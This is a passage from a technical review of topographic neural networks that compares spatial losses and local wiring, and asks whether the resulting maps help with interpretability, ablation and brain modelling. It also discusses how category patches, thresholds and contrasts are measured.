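A designer can limit connections to nearby units instead of adding a term that compares units. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut did this in 2022 with their interactive topographic network. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* (Doshi and Konkle, 2023) describes the model as replacing the fully connected layers at the end of an image network with three locally connected sheets, which have coupled excitatory and inhibitory processes. After training on faces, objects and scenes, the sheets had clusters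 for these categories.

Local wiring doesn't guarantee that neighbours respond alike. Suppose two neighbouring units both receive input from units $a$ and $b$, which vary independently and by the same amount. The neighbours respond identically if both compute $a+b$, but their responses are uncorrelated if one computes $a-b$ instead. Requiring positive weights rules out the second case, which is probably why excitatory connections matter so much in models of this type.

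According to Truong and Hasson's *Beyond topography* (2026), a 2026 model by Qian and colleagues averages the outputs of neighbouring convolutional filters. Averaging makes nearby units similar even before training. If each unit outputs the mean of a 3-by-3 square of unrelated signals, two adjacent units share six of their nine signals and correlate at 0.67. A smooth map in such a model is therefore even weaker evidence of learned organisation than one produced by a spatial loss. Ablation is also harder to interpret, because silencing one unit after the averaging leaves part of its signal in the units around it.

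### Topoformer: local pools inside attention

*Topoformer* applies local wiring to a transformer's attention layers. In ordinary attention, each word has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one word's query with another's key determines how much the first word attends to the second. Topoformer arranges the dimensions of both vectors on a grid and multiplies each key dimension by the *sum* of the query dimensions in a circle around its position. A fixed matrix $M$ of zeros and ones records which query dimensions belong to each circle, so $QK^{\top}$ becomes $QMK^{\top}$.

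This favours smooth maps because the network can transmit a pattern more easily if it varies slowly over the grid. For example, with three query dimensions in a row and circles that reach one step to either side, a smooth query of (1, 1, 1) gives sums of 2, 3 and 2. An alternating query of (1, −1, 1) gives 0, 1 and 0, because opposite neighbours cancel out.

This change, which BinHuraib and colleagues call *spatial querying*, affects only the queries and keys. An attention layer also has values (the information that one word passes to another) and an output matrix applied to them. To organise these as well, they restricted the output matrix to local connections, which they call *spatial reweighting*. In preliminary tests, they needed large positive weights to encourage a full map, so they multiplied the usual starting weights by 10 and made the negative ones positive.

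BinHuraib and colleagues first tested both changes on a one-layer model with a 20-by-20 grid that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With spatial querying alone, the queries and keys had smooth maps, but the values and outputs did not. Adding spatial reweighting gave all four a visible order. They then trained a 16-layer BERT-type model, which learns to fill in missing words. Order was again strongest in the queries and keys and weakest in the values. Both models have a single attention head per layer, because separate heads would have had no order among themselves.

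An ordinary attention head could absorb Topoformer's $M$ into its key weights and produce identical attention scores, because queries and keys are linear functions of the same word vectors. If $M$ is invertible, Topoformer can also reproduce any ordinary head. The same argument applies to the values and the local output matrix. Topoformer's wiring therefore seems to steer training towards smooth solutions without excluding many others. As with Topo-Omni's projections, it is unclear how much this changes what the model learns and how much it changes only the coordinates.

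### Topographic autoencoders and self-organizing maps

A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each input into a few latent variables and reconstructs the input from them. In the topographic version by Keller and colleagues (2021), each latent variable has the form

$$t_i=\frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j W_{ij}u_j^2}},$$

where the $z_i$ and $u_j$ are independent random numbers and $W_{ij}$ is nonzero only if $j$ is near $i$. Neighbouring variables have nearly the same denominator, so they tend to be large together and small together. Their signs remain independent. One unit may be at 3 when its neighbour is at −2.8, and both may be near zero for the next image. This is another sense of "similar": neighbours are active on the same occasions, but their responses need not correlate. A perfectly ordered sheet of this kind could look disordered to a loss based on Pearson correlation.

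Doshi and Konkle consider this approach close to their own, which leaves the original network's features unchanged. They used Kohonen's algorithm to fit a self-organizing map to the features of a trained image-recognition network. Each position on the map has a prototype, a point in the network's feature space. The map has large zones for animate and inanimate things and for big and small objects, with smaller regions selective for faces and scenes.

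That is good evidence that category patches don't require topographic training. Faces were near each other in the ordinary network's feature space before Doshi and Konkle's algorithm flattened that space onto a grid.

The drawback is that a prototype isn't a unit of the network, so silencing a position on the map has no effect. An engineer can use the map to see which kinds of image the network treats as similar, but to intervene, they have to translate the prototype back into a direction in the feature space, which normally involves many units. This type of map is useful as an index and doesn't reduce task performance.

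### Similar weights against similar responses

All units in a fully connected layer receive the same input $x$. If two of them have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, their weighted inputs differ by at most $\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$. Apart from differences in bias, units with nearly equal weights therefore respond similarly to *every* input.

Units that respond alike need not have similar weights. Suppose one unit takes input only from a fur detector, and another only from a whisker detector. If every cat in the training images has both fur and whiskers, the two units respond identically even though they have no weights in common. A response-based loss doesn't penalise placing them side by side, while a weight-based loss pushes neighbouring units like these to take input from both detectors. Someone inspecting the response-based map may mistake the two units for duplicates, although a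 hairless cat with whiskers would activate only the second.

Truong and Hasson compared the two approaches in otherwise identical small classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), with the 11-by-11 grid in the second-to-last layer. One group of networks used their local activation loss, which they call *activation similarity*, and the other used a *weight-similarity* loss, the average Euclidean distance between the incoming weights of immediate neighbours. They trained ten networks with each loss at each of six strengths (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3), plus ten controls.

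Truong and Hasson first reported this comparison in a 2025 preprint, and the journal version reverses two of its results. In the preprint, Moran's I was negative for activation similarity. In the journal version, it is positive for both losses and rises steadily with their strength, so the earlier result no longer supports the idea that a local activation loss cannot produce a smooth map. On noisy images, weight similarity generally gave the more robust networks in the preprint, whereas activation similarity tends to in the journal version. Because the results are this sensitive to experimental details, small differences between the two losses deserve little confidence.

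Both versions report the same finding about functional localization. Truong and Hasson linked all pairs of units whose responses correlated above a threshold and measured how far apart the linked units were on the grid. Under the weight-similarity loss, linked units were close together. Under the activation-similarity loss, the distance between them grew as the loss became stronger, approaching 5.8 steps, the distance expected if every unit were linked to every other. Neighbours were slightly more correlated under the weight loss than under the activation loss, even though only the activation loss rewards correlation.

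Truong and Hasson measured how much each unit's responses varied by calculating their entropy over 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, entropy was clearly higher with weight similarity than with activation similarity. On MNIST it was slightly lower, but all the MNIST values were between 3.7 and 3.75, so the difference matters little. Both losses reduced the share of images to which a unit didn't respond at all, and weight similarity reduced it more.

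### How robust the networks are

Truong and Hasson tested robustness inside the network by adding random noise to the weights that connect the grid to the ten output classes. On MNIST, networks trained with weight similarity lost up to 5% accuracy, while those trained with activation similarity lost up to 20%. Weight similarity also beat activation similarity on CIFAR-10, and it beat the controls on both datasets.

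Part of this advantage may come from the scale of the weights. If all weights and biases going into a trained network's grid are halved and the weights coming out are doubled, the outputs stay the same, because these networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. But this change halves the weight-similarity loss, which measures Euclidean distance, so training favours it. It also halves the units' activity, so noise of a given size on the outgoing weights changes the outputs half as much. Truong and Hasson's noise levels for a larger network don't depend on the size of the weights. Scaling the noise to the weights would show how much of the advantage comes from the map. All-TNN uses cosine distance, which ignores the length of the weight vectors, so shrinking them doesn't reduce its loss.

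The larger network was a pretrained ResNet-34, which they fine-tuned on 100 categories of photographs with a 16-by-16 grid inserted before the output. They used strengths of 0.3 and 1.0 and trained five networks for each condition. Accuracy was about 89% in all of them.

| | Control | Activation 0.3 | Activation 1.0 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's I | about 0 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
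| Effective dimensionality | 52.9 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 38.1 | 21.2 |
| The same, with each image's activity scaled to equal length | 51.6 | 49.2 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 21.2 |
| Images that no attack changed | 25% | 29% | 36% | 40% | 50% |
| Similarity of the preceding layer to the control's | – | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The attacks in the fourth row used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that most harms the classification. Truong and Hasson attacked one typical image per category. The strongest weight-similarity networks resisted twice as often as the controls, but when an attack succeeded, it needed only a tiny shift, about the same size in all conditions. The method takes only one step, and some networks that withstand it fail against attacks that take many smaller steps, so this result doesn't show that these networks are secure.

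On photographs with white noise or pink noise (which is stronger at coarse scales), weight similarity preserved at most 1.3 percentage points more accuracy than the control. Activation similarity did worse than the control at the highest noise levels, although it had done well in the small networks. When Truong and Hasson turned random pixels black or white, the control was the most robust at four of the five noise levels.

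### Why the features change as well

These networks classified 100 categories as accurately as the controls, even though their effective dimensionality was 1.03, which would normally mean that a layer conveys almost nothing except one number. The third row of the table shows how this was possible. The activity of all 256 units rose and fell together from image to image, by amounts that had little to do with the category, and the categories differed in small deviations from this common signal. When Truong and Hasson removed the common signal by scaling the activity, the dimensionality returned almost to the control's level. The classifier's accuracy fell by only about 2% when it was given the scaled activity.

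The network had satisfied the loss by giving all units a strong shared signal, which makes neighbours correlate almost perfectly regardless of what other features they encode. The weight-similarity loss can't be satisfied this way, and with it the drop in dimensionality remained after scaling, so those networks did spread their activity over fewer directions. Low effective dimensionality in a topographic network can therefore mean either real compression or a shared signal, and the usual formula doesn't distinguish between them.

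The changes also reach layers that have no map. The last row of the table compares the layer *before* the grid with the same layer in the controls. A value of 1 would mean that both layers put the distances between the 100 images in the same order. Some of the difference may be chance, but Truong and Hasson averaged over five networks per condition and started them all from the same pretrained weights. Activation similarity changed this layer more than weight similarity did, although it produced a less orderly grid.

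In the small networks, the choice of loss affected which categories had dedicated units. Truong and Hasson called a unit a strong expert if it responded more to an image of its category than to an image from another in more than 90% of comparisons. On MNIST, most experts in the control networks were for the digit 1. With activation similarity, more of them were for 3 and 8, and with weight similarity, they were more evenly spread over 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. A unit that detects an 8 would therefore be easier to find in some of these networks than in others, although they all classified the digit about equally well.

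This should be expected of any loss that acts during training. The network lowers the loss in whichever way harms the task least, and that way varies by loss. Activation similarity leads units to share a common signal, weight similarity leads to fewer independent features, and All-TNN's loss leads to repetitive units at the edges. A map from a topographic network therefore describes only that network. Someone who has to inspect an existing model can't train a topographic version and assume that the original contains the same features. They need a map fitted after training, with the limits of Doshi and Konkle's method.

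## Four views of what the maps are good for

Researchers disagree about what topographic networks are good for. Some expect them to be easier to inspect, and others want a model of the brain. A sceptic can reply that the map adds nothing an ordinary network lacks, or that it wastes units. The same researchers can contribute to more than one of these views. Badr AlKhamissi and Martin Schrimpf, for example, helped build both TopoLM and Topo-Omni, and also produced some of the main evidence that researchers can find specialised units in language models that have no map.

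### An aid to inspection

The case that maps help people understand and control networks comes from remarks in four papers, which together make roughly this argument:

1. In an ordinary network, the units that serve one function lie scattered across a layer, and superposition mixes several features in each unit.
2. A spatial constraint during training gathers units with similar responses into compact patches.
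3. People can find, monitor and silence a compact patch more easily than scattered units.
4. A topographic network is therefore easier to inspect and intervene on.

*Topoformer* supports the first premise, describing the representations in most models as "disorganized vector spaces that are difficult to visualize and interpret". BinHuraib and colleagues expect spatial priors (built-in preferences for spatial order) to help future interpretability research, especially in larger models. Deb and colleagues claim in their conclusion that topography already makes models more interpretable, but their main experiments measure accuracy, dimensionality, compressibility and resemblance to the brain, not whether topography helps people understand a TopoNet.

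The third premise comes from AlKhamissi and colleagues, who write that topography makes interventions on Topo-Omni "anatomically targeted". Its clusters are compact enough to stimulate or suppress as a whole, while an ordinary network has no such localized targets. Compactness matters a great deal in brain tissue, because an electrode or magnetic pulse affects everything near it. In software, silencing 300 units takes the same effort whether or not they are neighbours, so an engineer needs some other reason to care about compactness.

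One possible reason is that a map narrows the search for units that work together. A sheet of 16 by 24 units has about $8\times10^{27}$ different sets of 16 units, but only 273 four-by-four squares. An engineer who doesn't know what to look for could silence each square in turn. Testing the 384 units one at a time is also easy, so the map helps only with functions that several units perform jointly, where silencing any one of them has little effect. The search also works only if the units that perform each function are close together on the sheet.

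Ranka and colleagues make the most explicit proposal, which is to add a spatial penalty during training that takes little compute. It would complement sparse autoencoders and activation patching, which leave the network unchanged. They call the penalty TopoLoss, but it sums the squared differences between adjacent units' weights, so it differs from the blurring loss that Deb and colleagues use. As the title of their paper says, they don't claim that single units become cleaner. They argue that if superposition spreads a feature over many units, researchers should study the group. This is a more modest version of the view, since they give up the hope of one feature per unit.

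### A rearrangement of what is already there

A sceptic can accept that the maps are orderly but deny that they give an engineer anything new. On this view, ordinary networks already contain selective units, a functional localizer finds them wherever they are, and an engineer can silence them from a list. This view also has to be pieced together from separate papers, which are about ordinary networks and don't argue against topographic ones.

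A network can have functionally specialized units even if they are not grouped together in its layout. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, ranked the units of ordinary language models by their selectivity on a language localizer. The ranking does not use position, so shuffling the units within each layer would not change which ones rank highest. Silencing the top-ranked units damaged language far more than silencing random ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language* (2025) reports a similar result for grammatical agreement. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers domains beyond language and describes groups of neurons that each matter almost exclusively for tasks in one domain.

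AlKhamissi and colleagues, who built Topo-Omni, partly concede this. They note that localizers allow similar ablations in non-topographic models, and that their method for proposing new brain regions can also use a version of the model trained without the spatial loss.

Truong and Hasson found that training with a spatial loss also changes a network's features, so the claim that a map only rearranges the network is too strong for maps formed during training. The sceptic does better to argue that, whatever training changes, an engineer can do everything with a localizer's list of units that they could do with a patch of the map.

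That claim depends on localizers picking out the right units, which they may not always do. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) found that silencing weakly activated units sometimes did more harm than silencing strongly activated ones. Units picked by the mathematics localizer often mattered more for reasoning about other people's mental states than units picked by the localizer for that reasoning. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the supposed language network may consist of outlier neurons, whose removal harms a model in general, and that the ablation tests did not check whether the damage was specific to language.

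These objections lend little support to the inspection view, because researchers use the same kind of contrast to label patches in TopoLM and Topo-Omni. If the contrast selects the wrong units in an ordinary network, it can also mislabel a patch.

### The dispute over cortical columns

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether spatial order in the cortex does anything. A cortical column is a vertical group of neurons that spans all the layers of the cortex and responds to similar stimuli. Vernon Mountcastle discovered columns in the 1950s while recording from the part of a cat's cortex that processes touch and other bodily sensations, and he later called them an elementary unit of cortical organization. *Columnar connectome* likewise describes columns as functional modules. Each contains tens of thousands of neurons that differ from one another but share a preference, so a single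 stimulus can activate the whole group.

In *The cortical column* (2005), Horton and Adams reviewed fifty years of research and came to the "disappointing realization" that columns may have no function. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the concept, they based this on ambiguous definitions, conflicting evidence and comparisons between species. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* gives examples of such comparisons for ocular dominance columns, which alternate between input from the left eye and the right. Tree shrews lack these columns, and in squirrel monkeys they vary between individuals and even within one animal, so vision in general probably doesn't need them.

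*Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes Purves and colleagues' view that columnar patterns are "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation". It also cites János Szentágothai for the opposite view, that modularity is useful both for the brain's operation and for people trying to analyse it.

Szentágothai's two claims should be considered separately. The layout of TDANN or TopoLM has no function in the computation, since shuffling it after training leaves the outputs the same. It may still be useful to an analyst, and the training that produced it may have changed the computation in useful ways. Biologists have trouble separating such effects because, as *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* notes, mutations that disrupt columns often cause other wiring defects.

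Boundaries are another problem that artificial maps share with cortical columns. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* explains that responses in the cortex shift abruptly about every 500 micrometres, yet stained tissue shows no anatomical boundary between columns. In a topographic network, the edge of a cluster usually comes from a significance threshold that the researcher chose. The network itself may have no edge there, because a spatial loss favours gradual change.

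### Hypotheses about the brain

Margalit, Rathi, Schrimpf and their colleagues build topographic networks mainly to explain the cortex. Their spatial loss uses the smoothness of responses as a proxy for wiring length, which is harder to compute. If a network develops maps like those in the cortex when trained for smoothness and an ordinary task, without any brain data, the same principle may explain the cortical maps. The model can then predict maps that neuroscientists haven't yet looked for.

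Some researchers hold this view explicitly. Rathi and colleagues write that their primary goal is to find out whether the smoothness principle extends from vision to language, and that they aren't trying to improve on benchmarks. AlKhamissi and colleagues present Topo-Omni as a source of testable hypotheses and a way to screen brain-stimulation experiments before trying them on people. They mention that clusters make interventions easier to interpret, but mainly as a help to neuroscience.

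A good brain model and a good tool for engineers can require different things. Rathi and colleagues average the activity of neighbouring units to imitate the coarse resolution of fMRI, which makes sense for a comparison with brain scans but hides detail about individual units. They also consider the separate map in each layer a limitation, because simulated electrical stimulation can't spread from one layer to the next, but an engineer who silences units from a list doesn't need it to spread.

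Even a close match between a model's maps and the cortex would not show that smoothness causes the cortex's organization. Topoformer develops clusters of language-selective units through local wiring, with no smoothness loss. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that developmental gradients, the statistics of the input and existing connections probably also shape the cortex, and that their model cannot be used to determine how much each contributes.

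### Redundant neighbours

Units that respond alike carry overlapping information. A layer has a fixed number of units, so each near-copy takes the place of a unit that could have detected something else. A spatial loss that makes neighbours alike should therefore use up some of the network's capacity. Truong and Hasson draw this argument from neuroscience and machine learning, but present it as only one side of a trade-off. The machine-learning research they cite concerns decorrelation in general, so using it as evidence against topographic maps is an inference.

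Their main example is Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that Zbontar and colleagues published in 2021. Like SimCLR, it uses two altered copies of each image, and it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$'s responses to one set of copies and unit $j$'s responses to the other, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first sum trains each unit to respond alike to both copies. The second penalises correlation between different units, which is almost the reverse of a spatial loss. Truong and Hasson report that this decorrelation improved classification accuracy, and they cite several other papers that found an improvement from making units' incoming weights less alike.

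The comparison with Barlow Twins has a weakness. Without the second sum in its loss, which decorrelates the units, a Barlow Twins network could minimise the loss by having every unit detect the same thing. A network that has to classify images or predict words already needs varied features, so it may gain less from decorrelation.

How much correlation costs also depends on what one measures. Suppose $n$ units have equal variance and every pair has correlation $r$. The eigenvalues of their correlation matrix add up to $n$, and the squared eigenvalues add up to $n+n(n-1)r^2$, so the effective dimensionality is

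$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r^2}.$$

For 100 units this is about 50 at $r=0.1$, 3.9 at $r=0.5$ and 1.6 at $r=0.8$. If $r$ is below 1, though, a later layer can still subtract the shared signal and recover all 100 directions. At $r=0.8$, 99 of those directions have only a fifth of the variance they would have if the units were uncorrelated, so noise disturbs them more easily and the information they carry is harder to read, though not necessarily lost.

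The relative spatial loss in TDANN and TopoLM doesn't require strong correlations, although losses that make neighbours' weights alike leave less room for weak ones.

Redundancy can also be useful. Truong and Hasson mention that similar units can compensate for one another, and that moderate correlations may act as regularization, which discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Deb and colleagues count it as a strength that TopoNets can be pruned, and their language models shrunk, with little loss. This is largely the same redundancy, since a layer that can shrink with little loss had more units than it needed.

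### Where the views part

The disagreement is about whether a map makes it easier to find features, ablate them and audit a network, and whether it reduces performance. Answering each question requires comparing the topographic network with the non-topographic control.

If the inspection view is right, the same stimuli should identify the units for known features more reliably in the topographic network. Averaging each unit with its neighbours adds little precision when the neighbours are very similar. For example, if nine units have the same mean difference between faces and objects, the same variance and pairwise correlations of 0.9, averaging them raises the t-value by only about 5%. A larger benefit would have to come from better features or from the map's usefulness as a picture.

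Ablation experiments often compare selected units with random ones. Under both the inspection view and the sceptic's view, the selected units should matter more, so this comparison cannot distinguish the two. The informative test uses the same localizer to select the same number of units in the topographic network and the control, ablates them, and checks whether the topographic network loses more of the target ability and less of everything else.

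The inspection view is strongest for auditing. A localizer requires an auditor to know what to look for, while an unexplained patch on a map might reveal a feature that nobody thought to test. A sceptic would answer that the auditor can group the units of an ordinary network by their responses, or fit a map to it after training. Comparisons should therefore include a map fitted to the ordinary control network. Ranka and colleagues list a comparison with a self-organizing map fitted after training as future work.

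The dispute over whether topography reduces task performance is partly about how strong the spatial constraint is. AlKhamissi and colleagues report no measurable drop in performance for Topo-Omni, while Deb and colleagues expect a trade-off once the spatial loss is too strong. If the redundancy argument is right, the drop will grow as the spatial loss gets stronger and shrink if the network has more units. The question also matters to neuroscientists, since Rathi and colleagues consider topographic vision models less useful as models of the brain if they sacrifice task performance.

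## Finding visual categories on the map

Researchers find out what a sheet contains by showing the trained network the kinds of pictures that neuroscientists show to monkeys and people, then colouring each unit by what it responds to. Many of the resulting maps resemble maps of visual cortex. Whether they help someone find a feature is harder to judge, because much of what the maps show is also present in networks without one.

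### Edges and movement

Margalit and colleagues tested an early layer of TDANN with striped gratings at eight angles and eight stripe widths. Preferred angle changes across the sheet about as smoothly as in a macaque, with smoothness scores of 0.64 to 0.83 for TDANN and 0.68 for the macaque. The sheet also has pinwheels, which the researchers detect by adding up the changes in preferred angle around the eight points bordering a location. The total is half a turn at a pinwheel and zero elsewhere. Pinwheel density is measured per square column spacing, where a column spacing is the distance between zones that prefer the same angle. TDANN has a density of 2.0 to 2.3, compared with about 3.1 in macaques and 0.2 to 0.8 in the non-topographic control.

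However, the spatial loss leaves fewer units with sharp tuning. Margalit and colleagues measured sharpness by circular variance, which is 0 for a unit that responds to a single angle and 1 for a unit that responds equally to all angles. Between 20% and 31% of TDANN's units scored below 0.6, compared with 35% to 50% in the control network and 45% in macaques. A search for edge detectors would therefore find more in the control network, but they would be scattered because it has no map.

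Gu and colleagues did the same for movement, using gratings that drifted in 16 directions. In the layer they compare with the middle temporal area, which processes motion, about 72% of units clearly preferred one direction to its opposite, compared with about 80% of neurons in macaques. A 2 by 2 mm piece of the sheet contained 24 pinwheels, or 6 per square millimetre, compared with an estimated 4.9 in macaques. This difference could easily be due to chance because the count is so small.

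Without a spatial loss, Gu and colleagues' direction map broke into fragments with more pinwheels than with the loss, while TDANN's control had almost none. This difference probably comes from how each group analyzes its maps. Gu and colleagues blur the map before looking for pinwheels, and blurring produces pinwheels even from random preferences, because the averaged angle has to change continuously from place to place. Margalit and colleagues discard locations where nearby units disagree too much. A pinwheel count is therefore hard to interpret unless the control's map was analyzed the same way.

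All-TNN, whose loss compares the weights of adjacent units, also has smooth orientation maps with pinwheels, and its clusters grow as the loss gets stronger. Lu and colleagues compared it with a network that had the same local wiring but no spatial loss. Neighboring units in that network preferred unrelated angles, so the photographs and the wiring are not enough to produce the map without the loss.

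In their 2023 preprint, Lu and colleagues describe the variety of features in the middle of All-TNN's first sheet as cortical magnification. In the brain, this term means that the centre of gaze has more neurons per degree of the visual field than the periphery. All-TNN instead gives each part of the image the same number of units, but how much those units differ from one another varies across the sheet. In the published version, Lu and colleagues more cautiously call this "reminiscent" of magnification.

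Lu and colleagues tested whether the variety matters by silencing a quarter of the units. At $\alpha = 10$, accuracy fell from 36% to 10% when the units came from varied regions and to 29% when they came from uniform ones. In the network without a spatial loss, silencing the *less* varied regions reduced accuracy more. An inspector can thus use All-TNN's map to see which parts of the image the network processes in most detail. The size of the effect depends on the set-up, though. Silencing half the units in varied regions left 58% of the original accuracy in the preprint, whereas silencing only a quarter left 28% in the published version.

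### Faces, bodies and places

For the late layer, Margalit and colleagues compared TDANN with brain scans of eight people, using the same 1,440 fLoc images for both. They first compared which categories resemble one another, regardless of where the units are. For every pair of categories, they correlated the selectivity values across all units, then checked how well the resulting table agreed with the human one. The agreement was 0.69 to 0.73 for TDANN, and 0.72 to 0.75 between one human hemisphere and another. The control, which has no map, reached 0.65 to 0.68, so most of the similarity to the brain doesn't come from the spatial loss.

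The control has no patches, so it fails this comparison. TDANN has a few patches for each category, and neither their number nor their area differs significantly from the human data. Two other topographic models matched the human data less closely. Blauch and colleagues' interactive topographic network had more than twice as many patches as people do, and a self-organizing map fitted to an ordinary network had patches that were too large.

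TDANN's layout only partly matches the human one. It has patches for objects, which people lack in this region, and a large place patch in the middle of the sheet with face patches on either side. To measure which categories lie close together, Margalit and colleagues divided the sheet into squares 10 mm wide and checked, for example, whether squares with many face units also had many body units. They scored the result from 0 (never together) through 0.5 (no relation) to 1 (always together). Faces and bodies scored 0.63 to 0.71 in TDANN and 0.66 to 0.72 in people. Faces and places scored 0.14 to 0.26 in TDANN but 0.40 to 0.45 in people, so the model separates them much more than the brain does.

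Deb and colleagues report a similar arrangement in a TopoNet based on ResNet-18 and trained on labelled categories. They compared its maps by structural similarity, a measure from image processing that is close to 1 for matching pictures and negative for opposed ones. The face map scores 0.79 against the body map and −0.41 against the scene map. They also mapped each unit's preference for big or small objects and for animate or inanimate ones, and these two maps score 0.46 against each other.

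All-TNN's last layer has clusters for faces, tools and places. Every unit in this layer receives input from the whole image, so a cluster's position on the sheet doesn't depend on where the object was in the picture. Topo-Omni's vision encoder has regions for faces, scenes, objects and written words, according to the EPFL NeuroAI Lab's project page.

### Contrasts and thresholds

Whether a patch counts as a face patch depends on what the experimenter compares faces with. Take a unit whose mean response is 1.0 to faces, 0.9 to bodies, 0.2 to written characters, 0.1 to places and 0.3 to objects. Comparing faces with everything else gives a difference of 0.625, and comparing bodies with everything else gives 0.5, so with enough images this unit would count as both face-selective and body-selective. Comparing faces with bodies alone gives only 0.1. Comparing living things with the rest gives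 0.75, the largest difference. Researchers could label a patch of such units a face patch, a body patch or an animacy patch, and the last label would fit best.

The stimuli also limit what a label can mean. The objects in fLoc are string instruments and cars, so TDANN's "object patches" are patches that respond more strongly to these than to faces, bodies, characters and places. In All-TNN's test, faces are the only living category, so a cluster for living things in general would look the same as a cluster for faces. Margalit and colleagues generated images that strongly activate each part of TDANN's sheet. They judged subjectively that the images for face patches often contained round objects resembling eyes. The units might be responding to round shapes, which are more common in faces than in corridors.

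Comparing each category with all the others also pushes the maps apart. Faces count against a unit's scene score, and scenes count against its face score. If units responded independently to $K$ equally common categories, with equal variance, any two of these contrasts would correlate across units at

$$-\frac{1}{K-1},$$

which is −0.25 for the five fLoc categories and −0.5 for three. Structural similarity isn't quite the same as correlation, so the comparison with TopoNets is rough. But it makes the −0.41 between faces and scenes less impressive than it looks, and the 0.79 between faces and bodies more so. Even the 0.79 is mainly about tuning rather than position. If someone shuffled the sheet, each unit would keep both its face value and its body value, so the two maps would still be alike. TDANN's overlap score does depend on position, which is why the control doesn't show the human pattern.

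The threshold matters as much as the contrast. Suppose these are the t-values for faces in a row of twelve units:

```
2  5  9  13  9  5  6  10  14  9  4  1
```

In the same network, the row has one patch of nine units at a threshold of $t > 4$, two patches of three units each at $t > 8$, one patch of a single unit at $t > 13$, and no patches at $t > 14$.

Margalit and colleagues counted patches using a separate t-value threshold for each system, with 4 for human brains, 8 for the interactive topographic network and 10 for the self-organizing map. They list a threshold of 2 for TDANN, but their maps comparing values of $\alpha$ show only units above 12. Adjusting the thresholds is reasonable because t-values from noisy brain scans and from a noiseless network are on different scales. Still, agreement in the number and size of patches is weaker evidence when the experimenter can set the threshold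 for each system. The smoothness of a selectivity map doesn't depend on a threshold, and TDANN did not differ significantly from people on that measure either.

They also ignored patches smaller than 100 mm². TDANN's late sheet covers 4,900 mm² and has 25,088 units, so the smallest patch that counts contains about 500 of them. This cutoff makes sense for a comparison with fMRI, but an engineer using it would miss a feature that only 20 units represent.

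### Are the patches a discovery?

Successful training under a global spatial loss has to produce clusters, so Truong and Hasson, in the journal version of their paper, call them an outcome of the training objective rather than an emergent property.

The argument can be made stronger, because it applies to every contrast, including meaningless ones. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each of $n$ images and puts it in group A or group B. Let $z_{ik}$ be unit $i$'s response to image $k$, standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and let $s_k$ be $+1$ for group A and $-1$ for group B. The unit's preference for group A is then

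$$c_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}s_k z_{ik}.$$

Suppose coin tosses split the images into two random groups. Over many such splits, the preferences of units $i$ and $j$ for one group over the other correlate at exactly $r_{ij}$, the correlation between their responses. If neighbouring units respond alike, even a map of preferences for a random half of the images will be smooth, with hills and valleys. A smooth face map is therefore no evidence that faces have a special place in the network.

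But the coin tosses will rarely produce strong selectivity. Most units will have a t-value between −2 and 2, whereas some of TDANN's category units exceed 12. The spatial loss doesn't contain the categories, so it can't determine which categories produce values that high. It also doesn't guarantee that category patches will form. Margalit and colleagues' label-trained network had none at the same $\alpha$, and their networks trained on noise or simple artificial patterns developed only the maps typical of early visual cortex. TDANN's object patches are further evidence that the spatial loss doesn't fix the outcome, since a loss that guaranteed a human layout would not have produced them.

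Given this reply, the patches still count as a result about the brain, because a smoothness constraint and natural images could have produced a very different set of categories. The reply gives weaker support to the claim that maps reveal features. Which categories are adjacent depends largely on how similarly the network represents them, and the category similarities in the control, an ordinary network, match the human ones nearly as well as TDANN's do. An engineer could learn from the control, without a sheet, that faces are more like bodies than like places. The sheet adds a picture of that relation, with some distortion from flattening many dimensions into two.

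The objection applies only partly to All-TNN. Its local loss allows several separate face clusters to form, so their number is a real finding, but the loss still rewards similarity between neighbouring units.

### What a patch adds to a list

A ranked list of t-values contains the same face units as the map, so justifying the map requires showing what the units' positions add.

False positives can form patches on a topographic sheet, so a contiguous patch of units that seem to prefer faces isn't good evidence of real selectivity. If an experimenter tests 25,088 units at the 5% level, about 1,250 will pass even if none of them prefers faces. If the units varied independently, these false positives would be scattered, and a patch would be good evidence. But neighbours on a topographic sheet respond alike to every image, including those that make units look face-selective by chance, so their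 t-values rise and fall together. Testing the patch on new images is a better check, and it works equally well for a list of units.

A map shows at a glance whether the selective units form one population or several. A ranked list of 500 face units doesn't show this, and it might mix two groups that respond to different faces. But an engineer can quickly compute the correlations between all 124,750 pairs of those units and use them to group the units. The correlations are also more reliable than the map, where two patches may look separate only because the units between them fell below the selectivity threshold.

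Perhaps the most useful thing the map adds is a view of each unit's neighbours. If the units in a face patch really detect round things, some units beside the patch may respond to clocks and plates but score poorly on the face contrast. They would be far down a list ranked by that contrast, but someone exploring the map would come across them. A search for units that correlate with the patch would also find them, in any network, provided the engineer thinks to run it and includes pictures of clocks and plates.

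So far the advantage is only in how the features are displayed. That might still be useful, since people notice things in pictures that they don't think to compute. A direct test would be to give investigators a topographic network and its control, with the same stimuli and the same amount of time, and count how many features they identify correctly in each.

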